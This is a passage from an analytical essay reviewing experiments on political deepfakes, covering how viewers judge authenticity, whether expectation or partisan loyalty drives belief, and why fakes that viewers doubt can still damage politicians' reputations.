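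In all these tests, the researchers told people that some of the material was fake. In another experiment, they asked 200 people only what came to mind. Viewers expressed suspicion of 32.4% of deepfake videos with sound and 6% of real ones. For transcripts, the figures were 7.3% and 4.8%. This is good evidence that people believe by default, since viewers did not question the authenticity of about two thirds of the fake videos. It is weaker evidence that implausible words alone are enough to make people suspicious, because people who only read the fake speeches rarely were. However, these speeches clashed less with expectations than Pelosi praising Republicans, which may be why so few readers noticed.

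Another experiment by Groh and colleagues supports the realism heuristic, at least for flawless pictures. They played real footage of the two presidents with either the real voice or an impressionist's. People recognised the impressionist about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage. Video seems to help viewers detect fakes when it has visible flaws, but to mislead them when it doesn't.

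### Fake stories without the video

Realistic video may not be the main reason people believe fakes. *Deepfake false memories* (Murphy and Flynn, 2022) tested 682 people in two experiments. Participants read invented news stories, some as plain text, some with a photograph and some with a deepfake video, and were then asked whether they remembered the events happening. Some said they did. Participants rated the deepfakes as convincing, but the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than text or a photograph.

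In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people deepfake scenes from film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered the remakes, and many remembered the fake version as better than the original. Short written descriptions were just as effective at causing false memories.

Neither study compared plausible stories with implausible ones, so neither can show that plausibility produced the false memories. But something in the stories themselves must have caused most of them, and it is easy to imagine having heard about a film with a well-known star in a part he might have taken. A false memory is also different from judging a clip authentic. A viewer can notice odd lip movements and later remember only that there was some film with Will Smith in it.

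This does not quite contradict Groh and colleagues. Their viewers were looking for forgeries, and video gave them more clues to check. Murphy and Flynn measured what people remembered about events, and pictures added little to a story that people could already imagine, so someone who wants to spread a believable lie about a politician may not need a deepfake.

### When viewers can no longer see the flaws

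Most of this evidence comes from fakes with visible or audible flaws, and such flaws affect credibility even when viewers have no expectations about the speaker. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used a lecture by an unknown presenter on viruses, which they chose as a neutral topic that viewers knew little about. They replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions, and the resulting flaws made the lecture slightly less credible. They ran the experiment in 2023, with tools that are now well out of date.

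Better tools remove the clues that helped viewers spot fakes. Groh and colleagues saw this with sound. When impressionists provided the voices, people judged audio clips correctly about 24 percentage points more often than transcripts. When the researchers used software to clone the presidents' voices in a later experiment, the advantage was only about 7 points (65% against 58%).

The same has begun to happen with pictures. Shykula and colleagues also tested their volunteers on an older type of fake, the swapped and animated faces in the CelebDF++ collection. The volunteers identified 74.5% of those fakes but only 52.6% of the newly generated ones, although they did equally well on the real clips in both sets. In the older set, they called 75.5% of the real clips and 25.5% of the fakes real, so they were about three times as likely to call a clip real if it was genuine. For the new fakes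 the ratio is 1.6. For the system that animates the first frame of a real video, it is 1.02, so a viewer's impression that a clip looks real is almost no evidence that it is genuine.

Suppose one viewer, judging only by the content and the source, thinks a clip is 30% likely to be genuine, and another thinks a more typical clip is 80% likely to be. Both then look closely and decide that their clip looks real. The starting percentages are invented, but the ratios are the ones above.

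| Type of fake in circulation | Belief in the untypical clip | Belief in the typical clip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older face swaps and animated faces | 56% | 92% | 36 points |
| New systems on average | 41% | 87% | 46 points |
| System that animates a real first frame | 30% | 80% | 50 points |

As the flaws disappear, viewers learn less from looking closely, so plausibility matters more. Both viewers end up closer to what they first believed, and the gap between the typical and the untypical clip widens. The calculation assumes that viewers know how good fakes have become and that they judge the look of a clip separately from its content, which the Pelosi viewers did not do.

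Not every system is that good yet. The volunteers still recognised about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, two of the four commercial systems. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised 79% of the clips generated from a still image, the method that Shykula and colleagues' volunteers found hardest to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers recognised 60.3% of generated crisis videos and took 33.9% for real. But a forger can choose the best system, so averages across systems understate the problem.

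People in these studies also often doubted genuine footage. The reviewers judged 22.8% of real crisis videos to be generated, and Sarfraz and colleagues' participants recognised only 64% of real clips as real and tended to assume that clips were synthetic. People may no longer believe videos by default. They may also have been suspicious because researchers asked them to look for fakes, since only 6% of real videos aroused suspicion when Groh and colleagues did not ask.

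Hameleers and colleagues expect viewers to keep rejecting implausible fakes however good the technology gets. But the viewers they studied could still find flaws once they were suspicious, so it is unclear how viewers will react to an implausible video when they can find nothing wrong with it. The closest thing to such a video is real footage of a politician saying something unexpected.

An early version of *Human Detection of Political Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Picard, 2022) compared how well people told real from fake in silent videos with and without subtitles, which let viewers know what the politician was saying. Across all the speeches, subtitles made people 4.7 percentage points more accurate. But when a speech clashed with the politician's known views, subtitles made them 5.0 points less accurate. This drop came mainly from real clips,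 on which accuracy fell by 6.8 points, while subtitles made no clear difference on fake ones.

The loss in accuracy was largest among people who got all three questions wrong on a short test of whether they reflect before answering. They were 17.5 points less accurate on real, out-of-character clips when they could read the words. People who answered all three correctly showed no loss. Out-of-character words did make people suspicious, as truth-default theory predicts, but here the suspicion did not help them find the fakes. The least reflective people paid less attention to the picture and went by what they thought the politician would say.

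The effect is modest, perhaps because the clashing speeches departed only mildly from the politician's views. When 84 people rated how well each speech fitted those views, the average ratings of the matching and clashing speeches were less than half a standard deviation apart. A starker clash might have reduced the credibility of real footage more. Even so, viewers doubted implausible footage that contained no forgery, which suggests that Hameleers and colleagues are right to expect viewers to keep resisting implausible fakes. Viewers will also resist genuine recordings of people acting out of character.

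## Is it expectation or political loyalty that makes people accept a fake?

The member of parliament's opponents will probably believe the pensioner video more readily than his supporters will. They may expect such remarks from him after listening to him for years, or they may believe the video because they want it to be true, which is called motivated reasoning. If expectation matters more, a politician's record offers some protection even among opponents. If loyalty matters more, almost any damaging fake will convince some opponents, however out of character it is.

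Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoners as people who follow Bayes' rule but act as if they had received one extra piece of evidence, which favours whatever they want to believe. For a fake video, this becomes

new odds = prior odds × R × M,

where the odds are the probability that the event happened divided by the probability that it did not. M is above 1 for viewers who welcome the content, below 1 for those who dread it, and exactly 1 for those whose wishes play no part.

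Suppose a survey finds that opponents are 91% sure the politician made the remark and supporters are 34% sure. If R is 10, Bayes' rule produces these figures from priors of 50% and 5%, without any wishful thinking. But the survey results would be the same if both groups had started at 24%, with an M of about 3 for the opponents and about one sixth for the supporters.

### Why comparing supporters with opponents settles little

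Asking viewers for their priors beforehand helps separate expectation from loyalty, but it isn't enough. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that we cannot judge whether someone updated rationally without knowing how they interpreted the evidence. A supporter who barely reacts to the video may be acting out of loyalty to the politician, or may rationally distrust the video because he thinks the account that posted it often posts forgeries.

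The prior may also reflect past wishful thinking. Someone who talked himself into despising the politician ten years ago now responds to the video exactly as someone with good grounds for the same opinion would. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little proposes that people have a few core beliefs they want to hold and distort others to fit. Someone may reject a nasty rumour about a close friend in order to go on thinking well of the friend. A supporter could likewise doubt a video in order to go on thinking well of the politician, without caring about the video itself.

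Random assignment alone does not solve the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods as leading to a politically welcome or unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. Both designs change people's motives, but also other things that affect judgment. An experiment that attributed the pensioner insult to either a left-wing or a right-wing politician would have this problem, because viewers would differ in how much they expected the clip as well as how much they welcomed it. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself and that earlier studies have not done so cleanly.

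### The invented Warren scandals

The largest experiment on political deepfakes has this difficulty too. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who had sought her party's presidential nomination. They surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Each participant scrolled through a feed of real political news, and most feeds also contained either a fake scandal or a genuine attack advertisement. The fake scandal appeared as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or an openly acted skit.

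The researchers hired a professional Warren impersonator. To make the scripts believable, they studied Democrats' past hot-mic gaffes and imitated Warren's way of speaking, according to Nieman Lab. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the video deceived 42% of participants, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The deepfake also made people feel worse about Warren, but not clearly more than the other fake formats or the attack advertisement did.

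In an early version of the paper, 47% of viewers leaned towards believing the deepfake, and 30% leaned towards believing even the skit. Some of the belief in the deepfake may therefore reflect guesswork, or what people already thought of Warren.

Republicans believed the scandals more often than Democrats did, and people who scored high on a measure of sexism believed them more often than those who scored low. Within each group, the format made little difference. Either explanation fits these results. A sexist viewer may expect a woman in politics to be two-faced or may enjoy seeing her embarrassed, and a sexism score does not show which.

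Political knowledge did not help people spot the Warren fakes. People aged 65 and over were no worse at spotting fakes than younger people, although fake news soured their feelings more.

In a second experiment, the same participants sorted eight news videos into real and fake. Politically knowledgeable participants did best, sorting about 60% correctly, and those with high digital literacy also did well. Knowing what Warren tends to say does little to help people spot a fake whose script imitates it, but such knowledge does help with more sensational fakes. Only 21% of participants recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. The second figure is weak evidence about Trump's reputation, because anyone following the news knew that he was still president.

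Republicans and Democrats differed most over genuine footage and much less over the deepfakes. The recording of Barack Obama talking to Russia's president near an open microphone seemed authentic to 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats. Few people in an earlier experiment believed it either. A real address in which Trump urged caution about COVID-19 seemed authentic to 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

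Barari and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, but they may have other causes. Democrats may have doubted the COVID-19 address because it didn't fit what they expected from Trump, who had so often played down the virus. Republicans may have recognised the Obama clip because the outlets they followed had shown it more often.

Nieman Lab suggests that some partisans were judging whether a clip portrayed the politician fairly, rather than whether it was real. A Democrat could know that Trump gave the address and still call the video fake because it misrepresents his conduct during the pandemic. If so, part of the gap doesn't reflect beliefs about authenticity.

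### Headlines that suit one side

Studies of written news have measured how much political fit matters compared with truth. In early 2020, when Trump was running for re-election, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024, *When politics trumps truth*) showed American adults headlines about him. Each participant saw four flattering headlines and four unflattering ones, and two in each group were real and two were invented. Participants also saw eight headlines on unrelated subjects, which helped disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers told them it was about memory and communication.

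Some of the inventions were modest and others outlandish. One had Trump beating a chess grandmaster, and another had him at an orgy dressed as the Pope.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each story was to be true. In the larger of two samples, Schwalbe and colleagues found that headlines that suited a participant's view of Trump scored 1.17 points higher than those that did not, while real headlines scored only 0.51 points higher than fake ones. Participants rated fake headlines that suited their view 0.65 points above real ones that did not. Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows “politics can trump truth” to a surprising degree*, quotes the paper's overall estimate that political fit affected belief 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as truth did. For willingness to share a story, the ratio was 3.4 to 3.7.

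These ratios depend heavily on the choice of headlines. Truth would have mattered more with cruder forgeries, and politics would have mattered less with milder partisan content. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* mentions a 2021 review that found almost the reverse, with truth counting more than four times as much as political fit. The Stanford team attributes the difference to its methods, since earlier studies used existing headlines, often showed the news source and told participants what the research was about.

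As with the videos, people disagreed along political lines more about real headlines than about fake ones. The gap between welcome and unwelcome headlines was 1.27 points for real stories and 1.07 for invented ones, so rejecting unwelcome true stories was a slightly bigger problem than believing welcome false ones.

But a headline that suits Trump supporters usually also seems likely to them. Someone who considers Trump brilliant may find the chess story less absurd than his critics do. One of the best predictors of the bias was a one-sided media diet, which could strengthen loyalty but would also give people different information. The best predictor was the belief that one's own side is more objective than the other, and people who sincerely believe this have a reason to trust news that agrees with their side.

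Reflective people are not obviously less partisan. In the Trump study, people who scored higher on a test of whether they think before answering were more biased towards welcome fakes over unwelcome truths. This could mean that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. However, *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's beliefs after seeing evidence with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold, and reports that more analytical people came closer to that standard.

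### A lower threshold for welcome news

Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, treat the problem as one of signal detection, a method that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of true headlines a person accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

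sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A person who accepts every headline has a very low threshold, whatever their sensitivity. Partisan bias here is the difference between a person's thresholds for unwelcome and welcome headlines.

The four experiments had 2,423 participants. In the first, 373 Democrats and Republicans read 60 headlines without sources. Some judged whether each headline was true, and others said whether they would share it. Those judging truth were equally good at telling true from false whichever side a headline favoured, but they had a much lower threshold for calling a headline true when it favoured their own party. Those deciding what to share were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Over the four experiments, partisan bias predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than a poor ability to tell true from false did.

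People who thought they were good at spotting made-up news were somewhat better at it, but they were also more partisan. Confidence in one's own judgment therefore seems a poor safeguard.

Honest expectations, as well as political loyalty, can make people apply different thresholds for believing headlines that favour different parties. In the standard version of the theory, a person who only wants to be right should set the threshold at the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by their sensitivity, where p is the share of such headlines they expect to be true. For example, an invented reader with a sensitivity of 1, who expects 60% of headlines favouring her party and 40% of those favouring the other to be true, should set thresholds of about −0.41 and 0.41 respectively.

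| Headlines | Threshold | True ones accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour her party | −0.41 | 82% | 46% |
| Favour the other party | 0.41 | 54% | 18% |

She would look strongly biased, even though her wishes don't affect her judgements. With a sensitivity of only 0.5, expectations of 55% and 45% would justify the same two thresholds, because people who can barely tell true from false have to rely more on what they expect. When Schwalbe and colleagues reanalysed their headlines in this way, they found a sensitivity of about 0.34 and thresholds about 0.7 apart. Fairly small differences in expectation could explain a gap of that size.

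### What Pelosi's viewers wrote

The Pelosi experiment offers a better comparison because two of its fakes showed her saying things that many Republicans would presumably have liked to hear but hardly anyone expected. In them, she praised the Republican Party or attacked her own. If people believed what they wanted to hear, Republicans should have accepted these videos more readily than Democrats did.

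Hameleers and colleagues found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in how often they called a video a deepfake, or in how well they told the deepfakes from the real video. This is only weak evidence for expectation, because the estimates are very imprecise. They estimated that the odds differed by a factor of 2.8 between the parties, but their standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.6 to 14, so the study could easily have missed a large partisan difference. They also did not analyse the unexpected scripts separately from the call for unity, which gave Republicans less to enjoy.

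The researchers also sorted viewers' written responses by motive. They classified 36.2% as motivated by accuracy, because the viewer argued from evidence such as Pelosi's record or the movement of her lips. Only 4.1% were defensive, meaning the viewer rejected the video out of dislike for Pelosi.

These figures show the kinds of reasons people give, but they are weak evidence of people's motives. Few people will write that they rejected a video because they can't stand the speaker. Someone who wants a video to be fake has a motive to examine the speaker's lips, and a comment about them would count as a concern for accuracy.

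### A bad reputation does not make every fake believable

Yu-Leung Ng's *An error management approach to perceived fakeness of deepfakes* (2022) suggests that a bad reputation doesn't make every fake believable, even if people expect the worst of those they distrust. The 601 participants watched either real or deepfake videos of Trump and Obama, and some were also told that the videos were deepfakes. They then rated how fake each video and its message seemed, and how dangerous and trustworthy they found the politician.

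Participants who thought a politician dangerous tended to call his message fake even when the video was real, while those who thought him trustworthy tended to accept deepfakes of him as real. Ng explains this by *error management theory*, which holds that people who are unsure prefer the mistake that would harm them less. Wrongly trusting a dangerous man could harm them more than wrongly ignoring him. On this account, viewers might treat a video as fake even if they suspect it is genuine, so what they say about it depends on the stakes as well as on their expectations and wishes.

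The wording of the questions allows a simpler explanation. In *An error management approach to perceived fakeness of deepfakes* (Wright, 2023), one statement participants rated was "What Mr. Trump said in this video is fake." A viewer who considers Trump a liar could agree with that while being certain he said it. Participants also rated the politicians after watching, so a suspicious video may have made its subject seem more dangerous, rather than a dangerous subject making the video seem suspicious.

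Even so, the result shows that distrust does not always help the forger. A bad reputation is mainly useful for faking bad behaviour that people already expect. The pensioner video works if viewers believe that the politician said the words, and a reputation for contempt makes that easier. A fake that gives false instructions works only if people also believe what the speaker tells them, so it needs a trusted voice. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice encouraged residents to skip the vote, as Washington University in St. Louis recounts. Such a call should work best on people who trust Biden.

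### How strong are wishes on their own?

Thaler found a way to remove expectation altogether. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on politically charged subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their figure, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

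Participants thought the answer was equally likely to be on either side, so both sources were equally likely to send either message. R is therefore 1, and a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the message. Participants still thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect was larger among stronger partisans, and Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later.

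This is good evidence that wishes affect belief, but the effect is modest. A gap of 9 points around 50% corresponds to an M of about 1.2 for welcome messages and its inverse for unwelcome ones. If an opponent and a supporter both started at 24%, these values would leave them at about 79% and 72% after seeing the pensioner video, with R at 10. Different priors alone, of 50% and 5%, would leave them at 91% and 34%. However, a crime statistic is probably less upsetting than a video that disgraces someone's favourite politician, so wishes may matter more with fakes.

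Little and Nunnari used more natural material and a different principle, that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. In their first study, participants learned which party's politicians supported real ballot propositions, either before or after reading arguments about them. If loyalty distorts how people weigh arguments, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes first. Endorsements had no greater effect when they came first, even though an endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did.

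In a second study without party labels, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposition if they had to argue for it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

These experiments suggest that honest expectations explain most of the partisan gap among people who only watch a fake. Wanting the fake to be true may matter more among activists or people who look for clips to use in an argument, and they may be the ones who spread it. None of this evidence comes from deepfakes, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

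### A design that would separate them

To test this with fakes, researchers could first give viewers a list of possible statements, preferably some days before they see any video. For each statement, viewers would rate how likely the politician would be to say it and how pleased they would be to learn that he had. The researchers could then choose clips for which the two ratings differ. For a viewer who opposes the member of parliament, the clips might look like this.

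| Clip | Expected? | Welcome? | If only expectation counts | If only wishes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He insults pensioners | Yes | Yes | Believes it | Believes it |
| He promises a popular tax cut before an election | Yes | No | Believes it | Doubts it |
| He admits that the opponent's party was right | No | Yes | Doubts it | Believes it |
| He gives half his salary to a pensioners' charity | No | No | Doubts it | Doubts it |

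Only the middle two clips can help distinguish expectation from political loyalty. The test would need both genuine and fake examples of each type of clip.

Even if researchers measure both answers, something else, such as media diet, could be influencing them. To rule that out, researchers would have to change expectation and desire separately, which they could do with an invented politician. They could randomly assign each participant a biography that describes the politician as either careless or guarded in private, and separately randomize whether the participant is promised a bonus for the politician winning a mock election or for losing it. The biography should change only what participants expect, and the bonus only what they want. The researchers could check this by asking the two questions again before showing the clip.

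Every clip should come from the same neutral source, and participants should say how often they think that source posts fakes, so that differences in R are not mistaken for the effect of wishes. They should give their belief as a percentage and be rewarded for accuracy. Among people with the same prior and the same R, any remaining difference in belief between those who want the politician to win and those who want him to lose estimates M. Telling some participants about the reward only after they have seen the clip would add an order test like Little and Nunnari's.

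A small bonus is a poor substitute for years of party loyalty, so such an experiment would probably underestimate how much wishes matter. It would also miss any influence that wishes have already had on what real voters expect of politicians.

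## Why can a fake that viewers doubt still hurt its target?

The fakes that viewers find most credible don't always do the most harm, which suggests that harm doesn't depend only on belief. In *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found the plausible deepfake substantially more credible than the implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more to delegitimize the politician, which roughly means making the politician seem less credible, loyal and trustworthy.

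This experiment closely resembles the one with Pelosi and had about twice as many participants, so the two articles may report on some of the same people. If they do, their agreement that plausible deepfakes are more credible counts as only one finding.

People who did better on a test of whether they think before answering rated the deepfakes as less credible. The researchers suggest that analytical thinking may make people more resilient. It may well make them harder to convince, but the least credible deepfakes did the most damage, so an audience's scepticism might not reduce the harm to the politician much.

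### Damage that fades within days

For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), the same three researchers and Marina Tulin surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times in 2021, the second time two days after the first and the third three days later. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the clips. Americans saw Pelosi either in a genuine address or in a deepfake in which she sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, either in a genuine address or in a deepfake in which he delivered an anti-immigrant monologue about protecting Dutch traditions. The researchers wrote both deepfake scripts to contradict what the public knew about the speaker.

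Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politician's existing supporters. Most of the damage had gone by the last survey. The Pelosi deepfake made her appear sympathetic to the Capitol riot. It changed Americans' opinion of her but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot themselves.

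Damage that lasts only a few days can still matter if the fake comes out two days before an election. The damage may also last longer if the fake keeps circulating.

### A poor forgery of a believable claim

The von der Leyen experiment has the most detailed figures. All of them are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
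|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine interview | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Weikmann and colleagues report the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but this is probably a misprint of 2.73, since only 2.73 fits their confidence intervals and overall average.

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet it lowered von der Leyen's integrity rating and strengthened a false belief about her. The false caption was more credible but had no clear effect on either measure. Average belief rose from 3.47 to 4.01 with the deepfake, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the average viewer moved from mild disagreement to neutrality rather than to agreement.

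This result is weaker evidence against the plausibility account than it first seems. Von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat, the genuine interview was about Christian values, and news outlets had reported discrimination against people of colour fleeing Ukraine. Weikmann and colleagues call the scenario "somewhat plausible". Viewers found the cheapfake more credible although it made much the same claim, so they probably doubted the deepfake largely because of its workmanship, including a voice imitator's impression of her. Viewers had a different reason to doubt the Pelosi and Buma fakes, in which the words were out of character. Someone who notices an odd voice can reject the clip and still think that von der Leyen probably favours Christian refugees.

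The question about refugees also resembled an earlier one about what the post had said, so some participants may have answered from memory of the post rather than from what they believed. The researchers tried to prevent this by placing the question among others at the end of the survey.

### Half-believing something serious

Viewers can doubt a fake on average and also think less of the politician on average, even if those who reject the fake don't change their opinion. In the Pelosi experiment, 38.5% of those who saw an implausible deepfake accepted it, and another 18.7% had doubts but weren't sure. Hameleers and colleagues report that one of the doubters wondered "if she really expressed those views or if this is a doctored video". Suppose that those who accepted the video lowered their rating of Pelosi by 2 points out of 10, those who were unsure lowered it by 1, and everyone else left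 it unchanged. The average rating would fall by almost a whole point, even though most viewers did not accept the video.

The same can happen within one viewer, such as the supporter who was 34% sure that the member of parliament had insulted pensioners. Partial belief can explain why a fake can have low credibility and still do damage, and why supporters react most.

It might also explain why the damage faded. If the Speaker of the House had really backed the rioters, news outlets would have covered it widely. Suppose that after watching, a viewer is 34% sure the speech was real, and would have a 90% chance of hearing more about a real speech within five days. Hearing nothing is then ten times as likely if the speech never happened, so the viewer's confidence falls to about 5%, where the supporter in the example started. Nobody knows whether participants reasoned like this, and their annoyance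 may simply have worn off. Even if they reasoned this way, it would not protect someone whose conduct newspapers wouldn't report anyway.

Partial belief less easily explains some results from the three surveys. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even worse of Pelosi but found the video no more believable, and fact-checks reduced belief without restoring the politicians' reputations. If damage came only from belief, it should have risen and fallen with belief. Believability ratings may miss small changes in how likely viewers think the event was, but they did detect the effect of the fact-checks.

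Weikmann and colleagues tested statistically whether the post's credibility accounted for its effect on the false belief about refugees, and found that it did not. But the test included people who saw the genuine interview, and trusting that interview was no reason to believe the false claim. This would have made any link between credibility and belief among viewers of the fakes harder to detect. The researchers treat the result as tentative.

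### Feelings that outlast belief

Another possibility is that viewers do reject the fake but still dislike its target. In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes after it had been fully discredited, even when the correction followed immediately. Thorson calls these lasting effects "belief echoes".

The earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two kinds of echo. In an *affective* echo, which is largely unconscious, the bad news affects people's opinion of the politician more than the correction does. In a *cognitive* echo, the person accepts that the claim is false but reasons that other bad things about the politician are now more likely to be true. In the pensioner case, someone might think, "He didn't say it, but they wouldn't have picked on him if he really cared about pensioners."

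Affective echoes occurred among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the false claim reinforced what someone already thought. This suggests that a plausible fake could do further harm even after everyone agrees that it is fake. Any such harm from an implausible one would come mostly from the unpleasant feeling it leaves.

An affective echo would fit the Pelosi and Buma results well, including the failure of fact-checks to repair the damage. A cognitive echo fits them less well, since it should be strongest among opponents, and supporters reacted most. But applying Thorson's results to deepfakes requires a further assumption. A reader who believes a claim until it is corrected has time to form an opinion from it, whereas someone who finds a video absurd from the first sentence may never have believed it.

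Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) came closer to that situation in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* by warning people before they watched. In two of their three experiments, participants saw what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated his guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 (definitely guilty).

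In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among those who saw the control version. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky report that the video influenced even participants who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. This is the most direct evidence that people can recognize a clip as fake and still be influenced by what it showed.

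Carter had no supporters and no record, so the effect doesn't depend on disappointing admirers. But participants knew almost nothing else about this fictional man, so when asked whether he was guilty, they may have treated the confession as part of the story even after reading that it was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also measured beliefs about guilt rather than dislike, so their results provide little evidence on whether people can still dislike someone after they stop believing a fake about him.

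Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used an accusation instead of a confession in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their first experiment, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Even those who read a warning first thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the crash. But the warning described the content as "likely to be false", so a careful reader could reasonably keep some suspicion of him.

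The researchers also varied the witness's accent, expecting participants to trust an Indian accent less than a British one. Instead, participants found the video with the Indian accent more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake, and they thought the politician guiltier after watching it. The warning made participants think the video less reliable and the politician less guilty. In this experiment, harm rose and fell with credibility, as we would expect if a fake harms its target by being believed.

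Weikmann and colleagues mention another possibility, the *sleeper effect*, in which people gradually forget that a message was unreliable but remember what it said. If so, the damage should grow with time. Pelosi's and Buma's reputations recovered instead, although five days may be too short for people to forget that a message was unreliable.

### Supporters have further to fall

Petrova reports that people who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings, mostly because their opinions were as low as they could be. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who already gives a politician a 1 cannot record a lower opinion. Part of the difference between supporters and opponents may therefore come from the scale. Researchers could check this with a measure that has no such limit, such as how much opponents would donate to defeat the politician.

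Supporters' opinion of the target had further to fall than opponents' did, which helps explain why supporters reacted more, but not why a video they doubted affected them at all. To be affected, they must either have half-believed the video or have kept an unpleasant feeling after rejecting it.

The result also fits poorly with the idea that loyalty protects politicians. Supporters had good reason to hope the videos were fake, and the scripts gave them strong grounds for thinking so. If wishes strongly shaped belief, supporters should have dismissed the videos and kept their good opinion. They may have dismissed them more often than opponents did, while the few who were convinced reacted very strongly, but average ratings can't show whether this happened.

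### When the implausible script is also worse

The implausible deepfakes may have done more damage simply because their content was more damaging. The plausible script in the Pelosi experiment was a harmless call for unity. If *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* used similar scripts, its main result would be unsurprising.

Hameleers and colleagues found that viewers rated the Pelosi clips as similarly negative and emotional, so it is less likely that one clip was just more unpleasant to watch. But ratings of tone don't measure D in the damage formula, which is how much worse each viewer would think of Pelosi if she had really said what the clip shows her saying. For example, a politician who praises the other party in a warm voice can still appal her own voters.

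D would also have differed between viewers. One person who believed an implausible deepfake was real found it "remarkable that she does this" and praised it as a strong statement. When a fake pleases some viewers and angers others, the average damage understates how much it hurts the politician among those it angers.

The von der Leyen experiment offers some evidence that D matters separately from belief. After seeing the deepfake, participants with stronger anti-immigration views rated von der Leyen lower, even though they did not find the fakes more credible or believe the false claim more. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the deepfake showed her supporting refugees from Ukraine. The same lie can therefore hurt its target more with some viewers than with others, even if they all believe it equally. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the effect was modest,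 so the finding needs to be replicated.

It may be difficult to write an implausible script without making it worse than a plausible one. When a politician says something that contradicts twenty years of speeches, people may object both to the remark and to the apparent hypocrisy of the earlier speeches. If the pensions campaigner despised pensioners, his whole career would look insincere, whereas the same remark from the notorious snob would only confirm what people already thought. Implausible remarks therefore tend to have a higher D even when the words are identical.

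Researchers could still separate the effect of how damaging a remark is from the effect of how well it fits the target. They would need a damaging and a harmless script that fit the target, and a damaging and a harmless script that don't. Before watching, viewers would rate how likely each remark was and how much it would lower their opinion of the politician. The researchers could then compare fakes that viewers considered equally damaging but not equally likely.

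### What "harm depends on plausibility" can still mean

When R is 10, a clip raises a viewer's belief in its content by 41 percentage points if they thought that content 50% likely before watching, by 29 points if they thought it 5% likely, and by 8 points if they thought it 1% likely. The 5% clip therefore does more damage than the 50% clip if its content, when believed, would lower the viewer's opinion of the target more than about 1.4 times as much. The 1% clip would need content more than about five times as damaging. A call for unity has a D close to zero, so almost any discrediting script would do more damage, even if very few people believed it.

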